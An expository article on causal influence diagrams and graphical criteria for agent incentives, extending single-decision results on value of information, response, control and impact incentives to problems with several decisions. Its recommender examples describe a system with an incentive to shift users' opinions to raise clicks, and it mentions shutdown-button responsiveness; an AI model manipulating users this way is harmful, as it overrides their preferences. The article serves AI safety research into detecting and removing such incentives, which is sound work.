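# Applying single-decision incentive criteria to causal influence diagrams with several decisions

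## Influence diagrams with more than one decision

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for uncertain events, choices and payoffs, and its arrows show how these affect one another. Decision analysts devised influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well. Since 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere have used them to analyse the problems that artificial agents face. They ask what an optimal agent would have reason to find out, respond to or control, and they call these reasons incentives. For problems with one decision, they have proved that simple tests can detect possible incentives from the shape of the graph, without numerical probabilities or payoffs.

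Many agents make more than one decision. A recommender system shows one post after another, and a reinforcement learning agent (one that learns by trial and error from rewards) acts at every time step. Some of the single-decision tests also apply to such problems, while others apply only under a condition on what the agent remembers. In some cases, it is not yet known whether a test applies.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

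The graph must be directed and acyclic, meaning that its edges are arrows and no path along them leads from a node back to itself. Chance nodes represent events that the agent does not choose, such as the result of a test or the consequence of an action. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes have numerical values, and the agent tries to maximize their expected sum. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. The descendants of A are all the nodes that can be reached from A along the arrows.

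An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the parent helps determine the child. An arrow into a decision is called an information link, and means that the agent knows the parent's value when it makes that decision. Information links therefore also fix an order in time.

Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, illustrate this with a pig breeder. He keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, at a better price if it is free of a certain disease. Once a month a vet runs an unreliable test, and the breeder uses the result to decide whether to treat the pig. The diagram has chance nodes for the pig's health and the test results, a decision node for each treatment, a utility node for the cost of each treatment and another for the sale price. An information link runs from each month's test to that month's decision. No link runs from the pig's true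 health to any decision, because nobody observes it directly.

So far this is only a graph. A model adds a finite set of possible values for every node and, for every chance and utility node, the probability of each value given the values of its parents. The decision nodes stay blank. The agent fills a blank with a decision rule, written π(d | observations), which assigns a probability to each option d for each combination of things the agent might observe. A policy is a full set of such rules, one for each decision. (Nilsson and Lauritzen use "policy" for a single rule and "strategy" for the set, which can trip up a reader who moves between the papers.)

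Once the blanks are full, the model gives the probability of every possible course of events. It is a product with one factor per node:

P_π(course of events) = product of P(value | parents) over chance and utility nodes × product of π(d | observations) over decisions.

The expected utility of the policy, E_π[U], is the sum of the total utilities of all possible courses of events, each weighted by its probability under the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

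*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) includes a small game in which a fair coin Z lands, the agent makes a call D, and the utility U is 1 if the call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The arrows are Z → D, Z → U and D → U. The rule "call what you see" has expected utility 1. Without the information link Z → D, every rule has expected utility 0.5, so the observation is worth 0.5 to the agent.

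### Memory only where there is an arrow

In the pig example, the breeder keeps no records of individual animals, so when he decides in the third month he knows the third test result but not the first two results or the earlier treatments. The diagram omits the information links from those earlier tests and treatments to the third decision. Under this limited-memory convention, an agent remembers an earlier observation or decision only if an arrow connects it to the present decision. Diagrams read this way are called limited memory influence diagrams, or LIMIDs.

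Earlier work often assumed "no forgetting". *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes this as the assumption that every decision may depend on all past decisions and on whatever the agent observed when making them, even where the diagram has no arrows for these dependencies. Any no-forgetting problem can be represented as an equivalent limited-memory one by drawing the missing arrows, which gives the graph perfect recall. Solubility is a weaker property that allows the agent to forget things that would not help it choose a good decision rule later.

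Full records make the set of possible policies much larger. Suppose that tests and treatments each have two possible values. Without records, each of the three treatment decisions has one binary observation and so four deterministic rules, which makes 64 deterministic policies. With full records, the third decision has five binary observations (three tests and two past treatments), which can combine in 32 ways. That decision alone then has 2³² deterministic rules, or over four billion.

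Finding the best policy can still be hard when there are fewer policies to choose from. In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) proved that deciding whether any policy exceeds a given expected utility is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no efficient general solution. The result holds even for very sparse graphs whose variables have at most three values each. They also note that the newer convention drops a second assumption, that the decisions form a single sequence in time. Under limited memory, two decisions can be simultaneous, with no arrow between them.

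### Where the diagrams come from

Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966. He and James Matheson later introduced influence diagrams to replace decision trees, which need a branch for every possible sequence of events. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s, but *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) dates the first use to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that had too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The original manuscript was a 1981 technical report that people had to track down themselves until a journal published it in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). Shachter (1986), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, gave an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from the diagram, without building a tree. Lauritzen and Nilsson developed limited memory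 diagrams in 1999, and their 2000 paper used them to remove information links that a decision-maker doesn't need. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) introduced the causal version in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, which covered only one decision and announced a second part on several. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) revised their definitions, which had counted events that the agent could not feasibly achieve. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, merged the two lines of work, again for one decision.

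### Reading independence off the graph

Whether an observation can help an agent depends on whether it carries information about the payoff that the agent does not already have. We can often determine this from the graph with a test called d-separation. The test uses paths, which are sequences of nodes joined by arrows pointing in either direction. Paths may run against the arrows because an effect can be evidence of its cause, as wet ground is evidence of rain. At each node in the middle of a path, the two neighbouring arrows form a chain, a fork or a collider.

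An example in Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper contains both the chain and the fork. A system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It cannot measure the user's physical activity, but it has a step count from a tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone.

- In a chain, activity → step count → estimated distance, information flows through the middle node until someone learns its value. Once the system has the step count, the estimated distance adds nothing about activity.
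- In a fork, step count ← activity → fitness, the step count is informative about fitness because activity drives both. Anyone who already knew the activity level would learn nothing more about fitness from the steps.
- A collider behaves the opposite way. In burglar → alarm ← earthquake, burglars and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other, and the path carries no information as long as the alarm is unknown. When the alarm rings, each becomes a possible explanation, and news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

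Let A and B be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let the collider C be their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the coins agree and 1 if they differ. The four equally likely cases for (A, B, C) are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Learning only that B = 1 leaves the probability of A = 1 at one half, as does learning only that C = 0. Someone who learns both knows that A = 1. Neither observation therefore has any value for guessing A without the other. Proofs about incentives often use this construction to build problems in which an agent needs every one of its observations.

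Descendants of a collider have a similar but weaker effect. Suppose nobody sees C, but a report of C is correct nine times in ten. If B = 1 and the report is 0, the probability that A = 1 is 0.9.

A set of known nodes K blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in K, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in K. If K blocks every path between X and Y, then K d-separates X from Y, and X and Y are independent given K in every model on that graph. If some path stays open, X and Y are d-connected given K, and they are dependent given K in at least one model on the graph.

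D-connected variables are guaranteed to be dependent in at least one model on the graph, but not in every model. The coins A and C are d-connected because an arrow joins them, yet when B is fair and unknown, the value of A carries no information about C. If B is instead weighted to land on 1 nine times in ten, C depends on A, because C is 1 with probability 0.1 if A = 1 and with probability 0.9 if A = 0. The fair coin is an exception, since Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models on a graph.

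### Structural causal influence models

An ordinary influence diagram implies that a decision affects the nodes downstream of it, but its arrows elsewhere may represent only correlation. In a causal influence diagram, every arrow represents causal influence, so an outside intervention on a node can change only that node's descendants.

Even this is too coarse for some incentives, because they concern what would have happened if something had been different. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains the gap with a garden sprinkler example, and the following is a variant of it. Suppose that grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. One possible explanation is that nine lawns in ten are healthy only with watering and the tenth is healthy only without it. Another is that eight in ten need watering, one is healthy regardless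 and one dies regardless. No experiment that turns sprinklers on and off could distinguish these explanations. Yet if a lawn is healthy with the sprinkler on, the probability that it would have been healthy with the sprinkler off is zero under the first explanation and one in nine under the second.

The structural causal influence model, which Philip Dawid proposed in 2002 under another name, removes this ambiguity. It gives every node its own independent random input, and these inputs contain all the randomness in the model. Every node except the decisions has a fixed function that computes its value from its parents and its random input. In the sprinkler example, the random input is the type of lawn. Decisions also have random inputs, so that the agent can randomise, but the agent's decision rule supplies the function. With a policy in place, the model is an ordinary structural causal model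 of the kind Judea Pearl developed.

In such a model, interventions and counterfactuals have exact definitions. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant or another function, and everything downstream is recomputed. A counterfactual does the same while keeping the random inputs as they were. The replacements can also be nested. In an example from Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, a recommender's posts affect both a user's opinions and the user's clicks. The nested counterfactual is the number of clicks the actual posts would get if the user held the opinions that different posts would have produced. This isolates the part of the recommender's influence that runs through opinions.

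An intervention of this sort comes after the agent has chosen a policy. Altering an observation may change the decision, because the policy responds to observations, but it doesn't change the policy itself. Deleting an information link gives the agent a different problem, for which it may choose a different policy. The value of an observation depends on comparing the problems with and without the link, which doesn't require a causal reading of the arrows. Incentives to respond to a variable or to control it do require one.

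### What a graphical criterion claims

A graphical criterion is a rule for determining a property of a decision problem from its graph alone. Many models fit one graph, so the criterion has to cover all of them. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model on it has that incentive. A criterion is sound if it rules out an incentive only when the graph does not admit it, and complete if it rules out every incentive that the graph does not admit.

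The coin game illustrates both verdicts. If the arrow Z → U is deleted, leaving only Z → D → U, the agent's call d-separates the coin from the payoff, so observing the coin is worthless in every model on this graph. With the arrow restored, the graph admits a valuable observation, as the original game shows. A criterion can easily be sound without being complete. For example, Carey and colleagues mention the rule that observations are useless if the decision has no directed path to a utility. This rule is true, but it does not cover Z → D → U, where the observation is useless even though the decision affects the payoff.

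Completeness does not follow directly from the results on d-separation. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that d-connection only makes it possible for the payoff to depend on the observation, and dependence does not make the observation useful. For example, the coin game could keep its graph but have the payoff U = D + Z, with D either 0 or 1. The payoff then depends on the coin, but the agent should choose D = 1 in any case, and its expected utility is 1.5 whether it sees the coin or not. A completeness proof therefore has to construct a model in which the information changes what the agent should do.

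The altered game has the same graph as before, so it still passes the test for a valuable observation, even though the observation has no value. Passing shows only that an incentive is possible. Carey states that graphical criteria give a definitive answer in only one direction and do not measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues thought in 2019 that a result like Meek's could probably be adapted to show that incentives are nearly always present where the graph permits them, but Carey still listed the question as unsettled five years later. A correct graph can therefore guarantee that a system has no incentive to manipulate its users, but showing that it does have one requires evidence about the actual probabilities and payoffs.

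### Why several decisions are harder

With a single decision, everything except the agent's one decision rule is fixed when we ask whether the decision could usefully respond to something, or affect something. With several decisions, the agent also chooses the other decision rules, so they are not fixed.

A game from Mauá and colleagues shows that whether one decision affects the utility can depend on the rule followed at another, even though the graph stays the same. Participants in separate rooms each decide whether to add a ball to an urn or remove one, without knowing the state of the urn or what the others did. Trying to remove a ball from an empty urn puts two balls in, and trying to add a third ball has no effect. The utility is 1 if the urn ends up empty and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two participants and the urn starts with two balls. If the first removes a ball, the second can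 empty the urn by removing the other. If the first adds one, the urn still holds two balls and the second cannot empty it, so the second decision has no effect on the utility.

Improving one decision at a time does not solve this problem. If both participants start out adding, neither can raise the expected utility by switching alone, so it stays at 0 even though 1 is achievable. Mauá and colleagues note that Lauritzen and Nilsson's procedure, which updates one rule at a time, guarantees only a local optimum of this kind unless the graph has the right structure.

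Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post from their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, criticise two obvious ways to reduce a problem like this to a single decision. The first is to hold every other decision to a fixed rule and analyse the one that remains, which ignores the fact that policies adapt. If the pig breeder started to keep records, the best use of the third month's test might change, and so might the best treatment in the second month, because its outcome would now be on file. An analysis that fixed the second month's rule would miss the change in treatment. The second way is to treat the entire policy as one large decision that the agent makes at the outset. This is legitimate for a lone agent, but it no longer shows which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to.

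## The incentive criteria for a single decision

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proved graphical criteria for problems with one decision D, covering value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives. Carey later extended most of these results from single variables to sets and added impact incentives. All the criteria are sound and complete.

We write V*(M) for the highest expected utility that any policy attains in the model M. The relevant utilities are the utility nodes that descend from D, since the decision cannot affect any others.

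### Value of information

In the coin game from the previous section, seeing the coin raised the best expected utility from 0.5 to 1. The value of information of a variable X is this kind of difference:

V*(M with the link X → D) − V*(M without it).

Adding the link requires no new probabilities, because only D gains a parent and the agent chooses D's decision rule. X must not be a descendant of D, because the link would then create a cycle in which the agent observes a consequence of its choice before making it.

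The criterion uses the graph with the link X → D, which is added if the original graph lacks it. The original graph admits positive value of information for X if and only if X is a requisite observation in the graph with the link, meaning that X is not d-separated from the relevant utilities given D and D's other observations.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school, so both have information links to the prediction. Its utility is the accuracy of the prediction. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade, while gender has no effect on the grade. The diagram therefore contains the path race → high school → education → grade → accuracy, as well as an arrow from the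 prediction to accuracy.

The path high school → education → grade → accuracy contains no known node and no collider, so it is open and high school is requisite. Gender's only arrow leads to the prediction. From there, one path goes directly to accuracy, but the prediction itself blocks it. The other goes back through high school, which the model also observes, so that path is blocked too and gender is nonrequisite.

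Soundness means that a nonrequisite observation never has value. To prove it, take any optimal policy and change it so that it treats every applicant as if the gender were, say, female. In any given situation, the expected utility is a sum over options of

(probability of choosing the option) × (expected utility given the option and the observations).

By d-separation, the second factor does not depend on gender. The changed policy therefore achieves the same utility for a male applicant as the original policy did for a female applicant from the same school. The original policy was optimal for both applicants, and the highest attainable utility was the same for both, so the change does not reduce utility.

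An agent can also ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once. If each of two observations is d-separated from the utilities given the other and the remaining observations, then the pair is d-separated from the utilities given the remaining observations alone. The same is not true of redundancy in general. If two thermometers always agree, either one is redundant given the other, but discarding both loses the temperature. Both thermometers count as requisite because the graph does not show that their readings are identical. With one decision, the minimal reduction therefore takes a single pass that finds all the nonrequisite observations and deletes their links.

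### Why dependence is not enough

Completeness is harder to prove, because a utility can depend on X without X changing which option is best.

An earlier attempt at a proof, in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013, first presented at a conference in 1999), went wrong here. The paper calls a variable required for a decision if the optimal strategy depends on it in at least one model, and a utility function relevant if changing that function alone can change the optimal strategy. According to Everitt and colleagues, the earlier proof assumes that X is required whenever the probability distribution of a relevant utility, given the decision and its observations, varies with X. But a distribution can vary while its mean stays the same. Suppose an option pays 0.5 for certain if X = 0, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability if X = 1. Its expected payoff is 0.5 in both cases.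 Even a change in the mean may not affect the optimal strategy, as in the earlier coin game with the payoff D + Z.

Everitt and colleagues found a second problem, in the criterion itself. Nielsen and Jensen test for d-separation by conditioning on all the decision's observations, including X. Taken literally, this blocks every path from X, so even high school would count as useless for predicting grades. Leaving X out of the conditioning set easily fixes this mistake, but closing the gap in the proof requires constructing a model in which the agent needs X. Everitt and colleagues published such a construction in 2019 and revised it in 2021. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, and separately Lee and Bareinboim, found the single-decision result independently in 2020.

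### The exclusive-or construction

If X is requisite, the graph contains two paths that end at the same utility U. The control path is a directed path from D to U. The info path runs from X to U and is open given D and D's other observations.

If the info path has no colliders, a version of the coin game is enough. The node at the start of the information flow is a fair coin, every other node on the two paths copies its predecessor, and the utility is 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected utility is 1 if it observes X and 0.5 if it does not.

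With colliders, the info path zigzags:

X ← S₀ → C₁ ← S₁ → C₂ ← … → Cₘ ← Sₘ → U

Each arrow here may stand for a longer directed path. Since the path is open, each collider Cᵢ must be, or lead to, one of the agent's other observations, which we call Oᵢ. The model is then as follows.

- S₀, S₁, …, Sₘ are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1.
- X copies S₀.
- Each collider Cᵢ is the exclusive-or of the coins on either side of it, Sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Sᵢ, and Oᵢ copies Cᵢ.
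- The payoff is 1 if D = Sₘ and 0 otherwise.

An agent that observes X can take the exclusive-or of everything it sees:

X ⊕ O₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Oₘ = S₀ ⊕ (S₀ ⊕ S₁) ⊕ … ⊕ (Sₘ₋₁ ⊕ Sₘ) = Sₘ.

Every coin except the last appears twice and cancels, so the agent knows Sₘ and gets 1. For example, with two colliders and coins that land 1, 0, 0, we have O₁ = 1, O₂ = 0 and X = 1, and the agent correctly computes 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0. Without X, the agent can tell where neighbouring coins differ, but it cannot distinguish a sequence from the one with every 0 and 1 swapped. The coins 0, 1, 1, for instance, give the same O₁ and O₂ as 1, 0, 0. The last coin is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent expects 0.5 whatever it does.

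In the published proofs, each coin is −1 or 1, and multiplication replaces exclusive-or. The product of two coins is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. The payoff is D × Sₘ, so its expected value is 1 with X and 0 without it.

The construction needs adjusting when paths overlap. If the info path meets the control path before U, the node where they meet does the multiplication and the later nodes pass on the result. The routes from two colliders to their observations may also meet. The 2019 proof handles this by letting a shared observation carry two separate values. The 2021 proof reroutes the info path through the meeting point, which becomes a single new collider. Each rerouting reduces the number of colliders, so the process must end. The construction sets all nodes outside these paths to a constant.

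### Response incentives

An agent's decision can respond to a variable the agent does not observe, if that variable affects something the agent does observe. Let D(ε) be the decision when the model's random inputs take the values ε, and let Dₓ(ε) be the decision with the same random inputs after an intervention sets X to x. A policy responds to X if Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

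The word "every" excludes responses that an optimal policy does not need. If two predictions were equally good, the grade predictor could use an applicant's gender to choose between them without losing accuracy. That policy would be optimal, but another optimal policy would ignore gender.

A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision D. Carey, Langlois and colleagues had stated the same test in 2020 as three conditions: X has a directed path to some observation W of D, D has a directed path to a utility, and W is d-connected to that utility given D and D's other observations.

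Soundness follows from the argument about value of information. Some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to D, an intervention on X cannot change any of these observations, so it cannot change the policy's decision. One optimal policy that does not respond to X is enough to rule out a response incentive.

To prove completeness, suppose that X has a directed path to a requisite observation W. The proof uses the −1 and 1 version of the exclusive-or model, with W = X × S₀ and X normally equal to 1. When X is 1, W reveals S₀, and every optimal policy gets 1. An intervention that sets X to 0 also sets W to 0, so W no longer reveals S₀. The resulting decisions are independent of Sₘ, so multiplying them by Sₘ gives 0 on average. The optimal decisions gave 1, so the intervention must have changed the decision for at least one setting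 of the random inputs. The proof changes the model slightly when X and S₀ are the same node. This also completes the proof for value of information, because if X is itself an observation and every optimal policy depends on it, removing its link must lower the best attainable utility.

In the grade example, the minimal reduction deletes the link from gender and keeps the link from high school. The path race → high school → prediction remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the model.

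In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defined a policy as counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute if changing the attribute would not change the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies violate counterfactual fairness if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Earlier work had shown that a violation is possible only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision, which is true of both gender and race in this graph. The response criterion narrows the concern to race, because a predictor can be optimal without using gender.

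The university could remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the model, but race would then acquire value of information. Race adds no information about the grade when the model has the school as an input, but it becomes informative once the school is hidden, so a model given race or a close proxy would use it. A change that reduces one incentive can therefore increase the other.

In other systems a response incentive is desirable. Designers would like an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, for instance.

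### Value of control

Value of control measures how much an agent would gain from choosing how X behaves. Shachter and Heckerman described it as the most that a decision-maker should pay a wizard to control the variable. Formally, the agent may replace X's function with any other function g of the same parents and random input. X has positive value of control if

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U after X's function becomes g].

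In the coin game, control of an unseen coin is worth 0.5, because the agent can fix the coin to land heads and then call heads. If the agent sees the coin, it gets 1 without control, so control is worth nothing. The graph still admits positive value of control, because other models on it have different payoffs, such as a bonus when the coin lands heads.

The previously known requirement was that X be an ancestor of a utility. Everitt and colleagues proved the tighter criterion that the minimal reduction must have a directed path, possibly through D, from X to a utility. This criterion also excludes variables such as gender in the grade example, which can affect accuracy only through an observation that the agent can ignore.

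To prove soundness, suppose the minimal reduction has no such path, and let the agent choose any function g. The result is another model on the same graph, so it has an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. Under that policy, X has no effect on utility, so restoring the original function leaves the expected utility unchanged. The agent could therefore have achieved the same expected utility without control.

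The completeness proof constructs a model for each of two cases. If the path avoids D, X is 0 by default, each later node on the path copies its predecessor, and the payoff equals the final value. An agent that can control X can set it to 1 and gain 1. If the path goes through D, the proof uses the response incentive model with X set to 0. W then carries no information, so the agent's best expected utility is 0. Setting X to 1 restores the information and raises the expected utility to 1.

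These two cases match two reasons for wanting control. In the 2019 paper's fitness example, a system recommends a calorie intake based on a step count. Making the user more active would improve fitness directly, while better tracker firmware would make the step count more accurate and so improve the recommendation. The second benefit depends on control meaning the choice of a function, because making the step count follow the user's activity more closely could be valuable, while forcing it to a constant would be useless.

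Everitt and colleagues also use the tracker to show that a variable can have value of information without value of control, or the reverse. If the system knows exactly how the firmware works, learning about its designer adds nothing, so the designer has no value of information. The designer still has value of control, because a more skilled one might have produced a better tracker. Dirty gym clothes have value of information because they are evidence of exercise, but they have no value of control because dirtying them some other way doesn't make anyone fitter.

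The criteria give these results for the original grade example, where the model takes both gender and high school as inputs. "Yes" means the graph admits the incentive.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | No | No |
| Race | No | Yes | Yes |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes |

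Education and grade have no response incentive because the model has no observation that they affect.

### Instrumental control incentives

A variable can also have positive value of control when the agent cannot change it. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a recommender chooses posts to maximize clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions. The graph admits positive value of control for the original opinions, although the posts come too late to change them.

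An instrumental control incentive concerns only variables that the agent can use its decision to influence. The definition uses the nested counterfactual U with X set to X_d. This is the utility that would result if X took the value that an alternative decision d would have given it, while the actual decision continued to have its other effects. X has an instrumental control incentive in a given decision context (a set of observed values) if, for every optimal policy π*,

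E_π*[U with X set to X_d | context] ≠ E_π*[U | context].

The 2021 definition does not specify how to choose d. The more explicit 2020 version by Carey, Langlois and colleagues required that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative d in some context with positive probability.

Suppose that political posts make a user agitated and apolitical posts leave the user calm. Political posts get 5 clicks from an agitated user and 3 from a calm one, while apolitical posts get 4 from a calm one. The optimal choice is to show political posts, which get 5 clicks. If the user instead had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, the political posts would get only 3. Since 3 ≠ 5, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions.

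A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility. This criterion uses the original graph, but with one decision the minimal reduction would give the same answer, because a directed path from D cannot return to D and so never uses an information link.

The first half of the proof assumes there is no directed path from D through X to a utility. Either D has no directed path to X, so the alternative decision leaves X unchanged, or X has no directed path to a utility, so changing X leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases the two expected utilities are equal. The second half assumes the path exists. Let D be 0 or 1, let each later node on the path copy its predecessor, and let the payoff equal the final value. Every optimal policy chooses D = 1 and gets a payoff of 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under D =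 0 reduces the payoff to 0.

In the recommender example, influenced opinions and clicks both lie on such a path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the numerical example, political posts would then score 3 and apolitical posts 4, so the system would choose apolitical posts. The graph would no longer admit an instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions, but it would still admit one on predicted clicks, so the system would still try to choose posts that the user likes. The approach works only if the predictions match the user's original preferences. A model trained on long browsing sessions could learn preferences that earlier posts had already changed, so Everitt and colleagues propose training it to predict how each post would do if offered individually.

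Even without an instrumental control incentive, a system may change people's opinions as a side effect. Carey therefore defines impact incentives, which compare the optimal policies with a baseline policy. There is an impact incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, X differs from its value under the baseline by more than a chosen threshold for at least one setting of the random inputs. A graph admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility are both descendants of D, so X need not affect the utility. For example, a user might prefer persuasive videos from the start, and a recommender that served this preference would change the user's opinions. One proposed remedy is to penalise the system for moving X away from its baseline value, but Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive to keep X there. Whether an effect is instrumental or a side effect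 also depends on what counts as the agent. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole learner and its utility is reward, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the environment. If the agent is only the component of that same physical system that maximises the current estimate, its effect on the next state is a side effect.

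### Where the proofs assume one decision

The soundness proof for value of information changes D's rule and keeps the rest of the model fixed, so it would still work if some of the other nodes were decisions with fixed rules. The proofs for response incentives and value of control also rely on the minimal reduction. With several decisions, deleting one link can make another link nonrequisite, so a single pass may not be enough to reach the minimal reduction.

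The completeness proofs depend much more on there being only one decision. They assign a function to every node on the relevant paths, such as tossing a coin, copying or multiplying. If one of those nodes is another of the agent's decisions, the agent chooses that node's function and may prefer a different one to the proof's.

Suppose the agent in the coin game also chooses Z, which was previously a fair coin. The agent can always choose heads and then call heads, which earns 1 even without the link from Z to D. Observing Z was worth 0.5 when Z was random, but it is now worth nothing.

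The exclusive-or model can fail in a similar way, for example when there is one collider, C₁, and it is a decision that observes both S₀ and S₁. The proof requires C₁ to equal S₀ ⊕ S₁, but the agent can set it to S₁ instead. The agent can then determine the answer at D from O₁ alone, without using X.

In the response incentive model, W has to equal X × S₀. If W is a decision that observes both X and S₀, its policy can set W to S₀ whatever the value of X. An intervention on X then leaves D unchanged, and the policy is still optimal.

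The models for direct control and instrumental control pass a value along a path by copying. But a decision on that path can output 1 whatever it receives. The agent then gains nothing from controlling a variable earlier on the path, and if D comes before that decision, the choice at D no longer affects the payoff.

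## What an incentive at one decision means when other decisions are also being chosen

When the agent in the coin game also chooses the coin Z, it can fix the outcome in advance and make the right call at D without observing Z. It can earn just as much by tossing the coin fairly and calling what it sees, but then it needs the information link from Z to D, because without it the call would be right only half the time. Whether observing Z is valuable at D therefore depends on the rule the agent follows at Z, and on whether the agent could change that rule if it lost the link.

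The single-decision definitions do not settle which of these cases counts.

### Fixed rules and joint optimisation

*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) defines two kinds of optimum that match these two cases. A policy is a local maximum if the agent cannot raise its expected utility by changing the rule at only one decision. It is a global maximum if no other policy has higher expected utility. Every global maximum is also a local maximum, but a local maximum may not be global, as the urn game showed.

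The value of an observation splits in the same way. Let σ be the rule at the decision D, let ρ be the rules at all the other decisions, and let V(σ, ρ) be the expected utility. With the other rules held fixed at ρ, the value of observing X at D is

max over σ of V(σ, ρ) − max over σ that ignore X of V(σ, ρ).

With joint optimisation, the agent chooses ρ as well, and chooses it afresh for each term:

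max over σ and ρ of V(σ, ρ) − max over ρ and σ that ignore X of V(σ, ρ).

The second formula is the usual definition of value of information for several decisions, and both van Merwijk et al. and Carey et al. use it.

A variant of the coin game shows how much the two values can differ. D observes a fair coin X and calls it. A second decision, D', observes nothing and chooses whether to play or stop. If D' plays, the payoff is 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. If D' stops, the payoff is a fixed sum s, regardless of the call.

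Suppose s = 0.8. The best policy is to play and call what the coin shows, which earns 1. If D' is fixed at playing, the expected payoff without seeing the coin is 0.5, so the observation is worth 0.5. If D' can change when the observation is removed, the agent stops instead and gets 0.8, so the observation is worth only 0.2. If D' is fixed at stopping, the observation is worth nothing.

As the first two numbers illustrate, the joint value is never greater than the fixed-rule value when ρ comes from an optimal policy. The first term is then the same in both formulas, namely the highest expected utility the agent can attain. The second term is at least as large under joint optimisation, because the agent has more rules to choose from. The inequality doesn't hold when ρ comes from a worse policy, as the example of the agent committed to stopping shows.

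Holding the rule at a later decision D' fixed means holding fixed how D' depends on its observations, but the choice itself can still vary. If the rule is "copy D", then D' changes whenever D does, and an analysis of D has to count that change among D's effects.

### Four versions of an incentive

Once the decision rules for the other decisions are fixed, those decisions behave like chance nodes. The result is an ordinary single-decision model, so the single-decision definitions of response, instrumental control and impact incentives all apply. Carey gives four ways to choose which rules to fix, two of which consider only the optimal policies of the whole problem, while the other two consider every policy.

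| Name | The incentive is present at D when the other decisions follow |
|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | the rules of any policy whatever |
| A-optimal | the rules of any optimal policy |
| E-optimal | the rules of at least one optimal policy |
| E-pre-optimal | the rules of at least one policy |

The A stands for "all" and the E for "exists". Carey compares the definitions to a distinction in game theory, where one can ask whether a statement holds in all Nash equilibria of a game or only in some. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.)

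Each version uses "every" or "some" twice, first for optimal policies and then for optimal rules at D. A response incentive in a single-decision model already means that every optimal rule at D responds to X. An E-optimal response incentive therefore requires some optimal policy for which, with its other rules fixed, every best rule at D responds to X. An optimal policy that responds to X is not enough. In the game above with s = 2, the agent should always stop. A policy that stops and calls whatever the coin showed is optimal and responds to X, but a constant call would do just as well, so D has no response incentive, even of the E-optimal kind.

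The A-optimal version is equivalent to the joint question. If ρ comes from an optimal policy, then a rule σ is a best reply to ρ exactly when σ and ρ together form an optimal policy for the whole problem. Pairing every such ρ with each of its best replies therefore gives exactly the set of optimal policies. So X has an A-optimal response incentive at D if and only if every optimal policy for the whole problem makes D respond to X.

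Value of information behaves the same way. The joint value is positive if and only if the fixed-rule value is positive under every optimal policy. The inequality above proves one direction. For the other, suppose the joint value is zero. Then some optimal policy does not use the link from X to D, and with that policy's other rules fixed, the link has zero value.

### Why each version implies the next

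Carey's first proposition is that the versions become weaker down the table:

A-pre-optimal ⇒ A-optimal ⇒ E-optimal ⇒ E-pre-optimal.

The first implication holds because every optimal policy is a policy, so an incentive present under all policies is present under all optimal ones. The third holds for the same reason, since an incentive present under some optimal policy is present under some policy.

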